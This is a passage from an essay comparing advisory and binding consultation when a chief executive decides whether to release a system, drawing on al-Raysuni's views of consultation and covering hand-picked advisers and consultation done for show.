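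Advisory consultation avoids this because the person who decides is also accountable for the decision. A defender of binding consultation can reply that advisers who vote should also be liable, with duties like those of company directors. But it would probably be hard to find nine well-qualified people willing to accept that liability, particularly representatives of the public with no company to pay their legal costs.

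### Hand-picked advisers

If the chief executive appoints her own advisers, both kinds of consultation work less well. On the advisory view, she learns less because she hears her own opinions repeated. On the binding view, she has a stronger reason to choose agreeable people because their votes bind her. If six advisers oppose release and three support it, she needs to replace only two objectors with supporters to win five to four. The release then looks more legitimate than if she had openly decided alone.

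A binding rule therefore does little unless someone else appoints the advisers, or at least prevents her from dismissing them before a vote. Al-Raysuni proposes elections for states, but a company has no obvious electorate. Employees could choose some members, users others, and a regulator or a university the rest. Each would bring its own bias, but that would be better than a panel with only hers. The same reforms are desirable but less urgent for an advisory panel, because an independent adviser who loses the argument can resign and explain why.

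### Consultation for show

A chief executive may also decide first and consult afterwards. This is mainly a weakness of advisory consultation, because outsiders can't easily tell whether she had already decided or had listened and not been persuaded.

She could cite a respectable authority, al-Raysuni, in her defence. He treats the stories of the angels and of Abraham's son as precedents for consulting people on settled matters, to teach or honour them. But in both stories the decision was God's, and a company's launch date does not have that authority. Announcing the decision would teach the staff just as much without pretending to ask them. Al-Raysuni himself uses the stories to argue that consultation must be even more necessary on complex questions where opinions differ, which include a disputed release.

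A binding vote is harder to fake, but the chief executive can still choose when it happens. If she asks the nine after the company has announced the date, signed contracts with customers and told investors what to expect, a vote to delay would embarrass the company publicly, and some of the six might give way for that reason alone. She could make the consultation more credible by asking before she sets a date and writing down in advance which test results would persuade her to wait. If she then got those results and released the system anyway, the advisers would at least know that she had not been listening.
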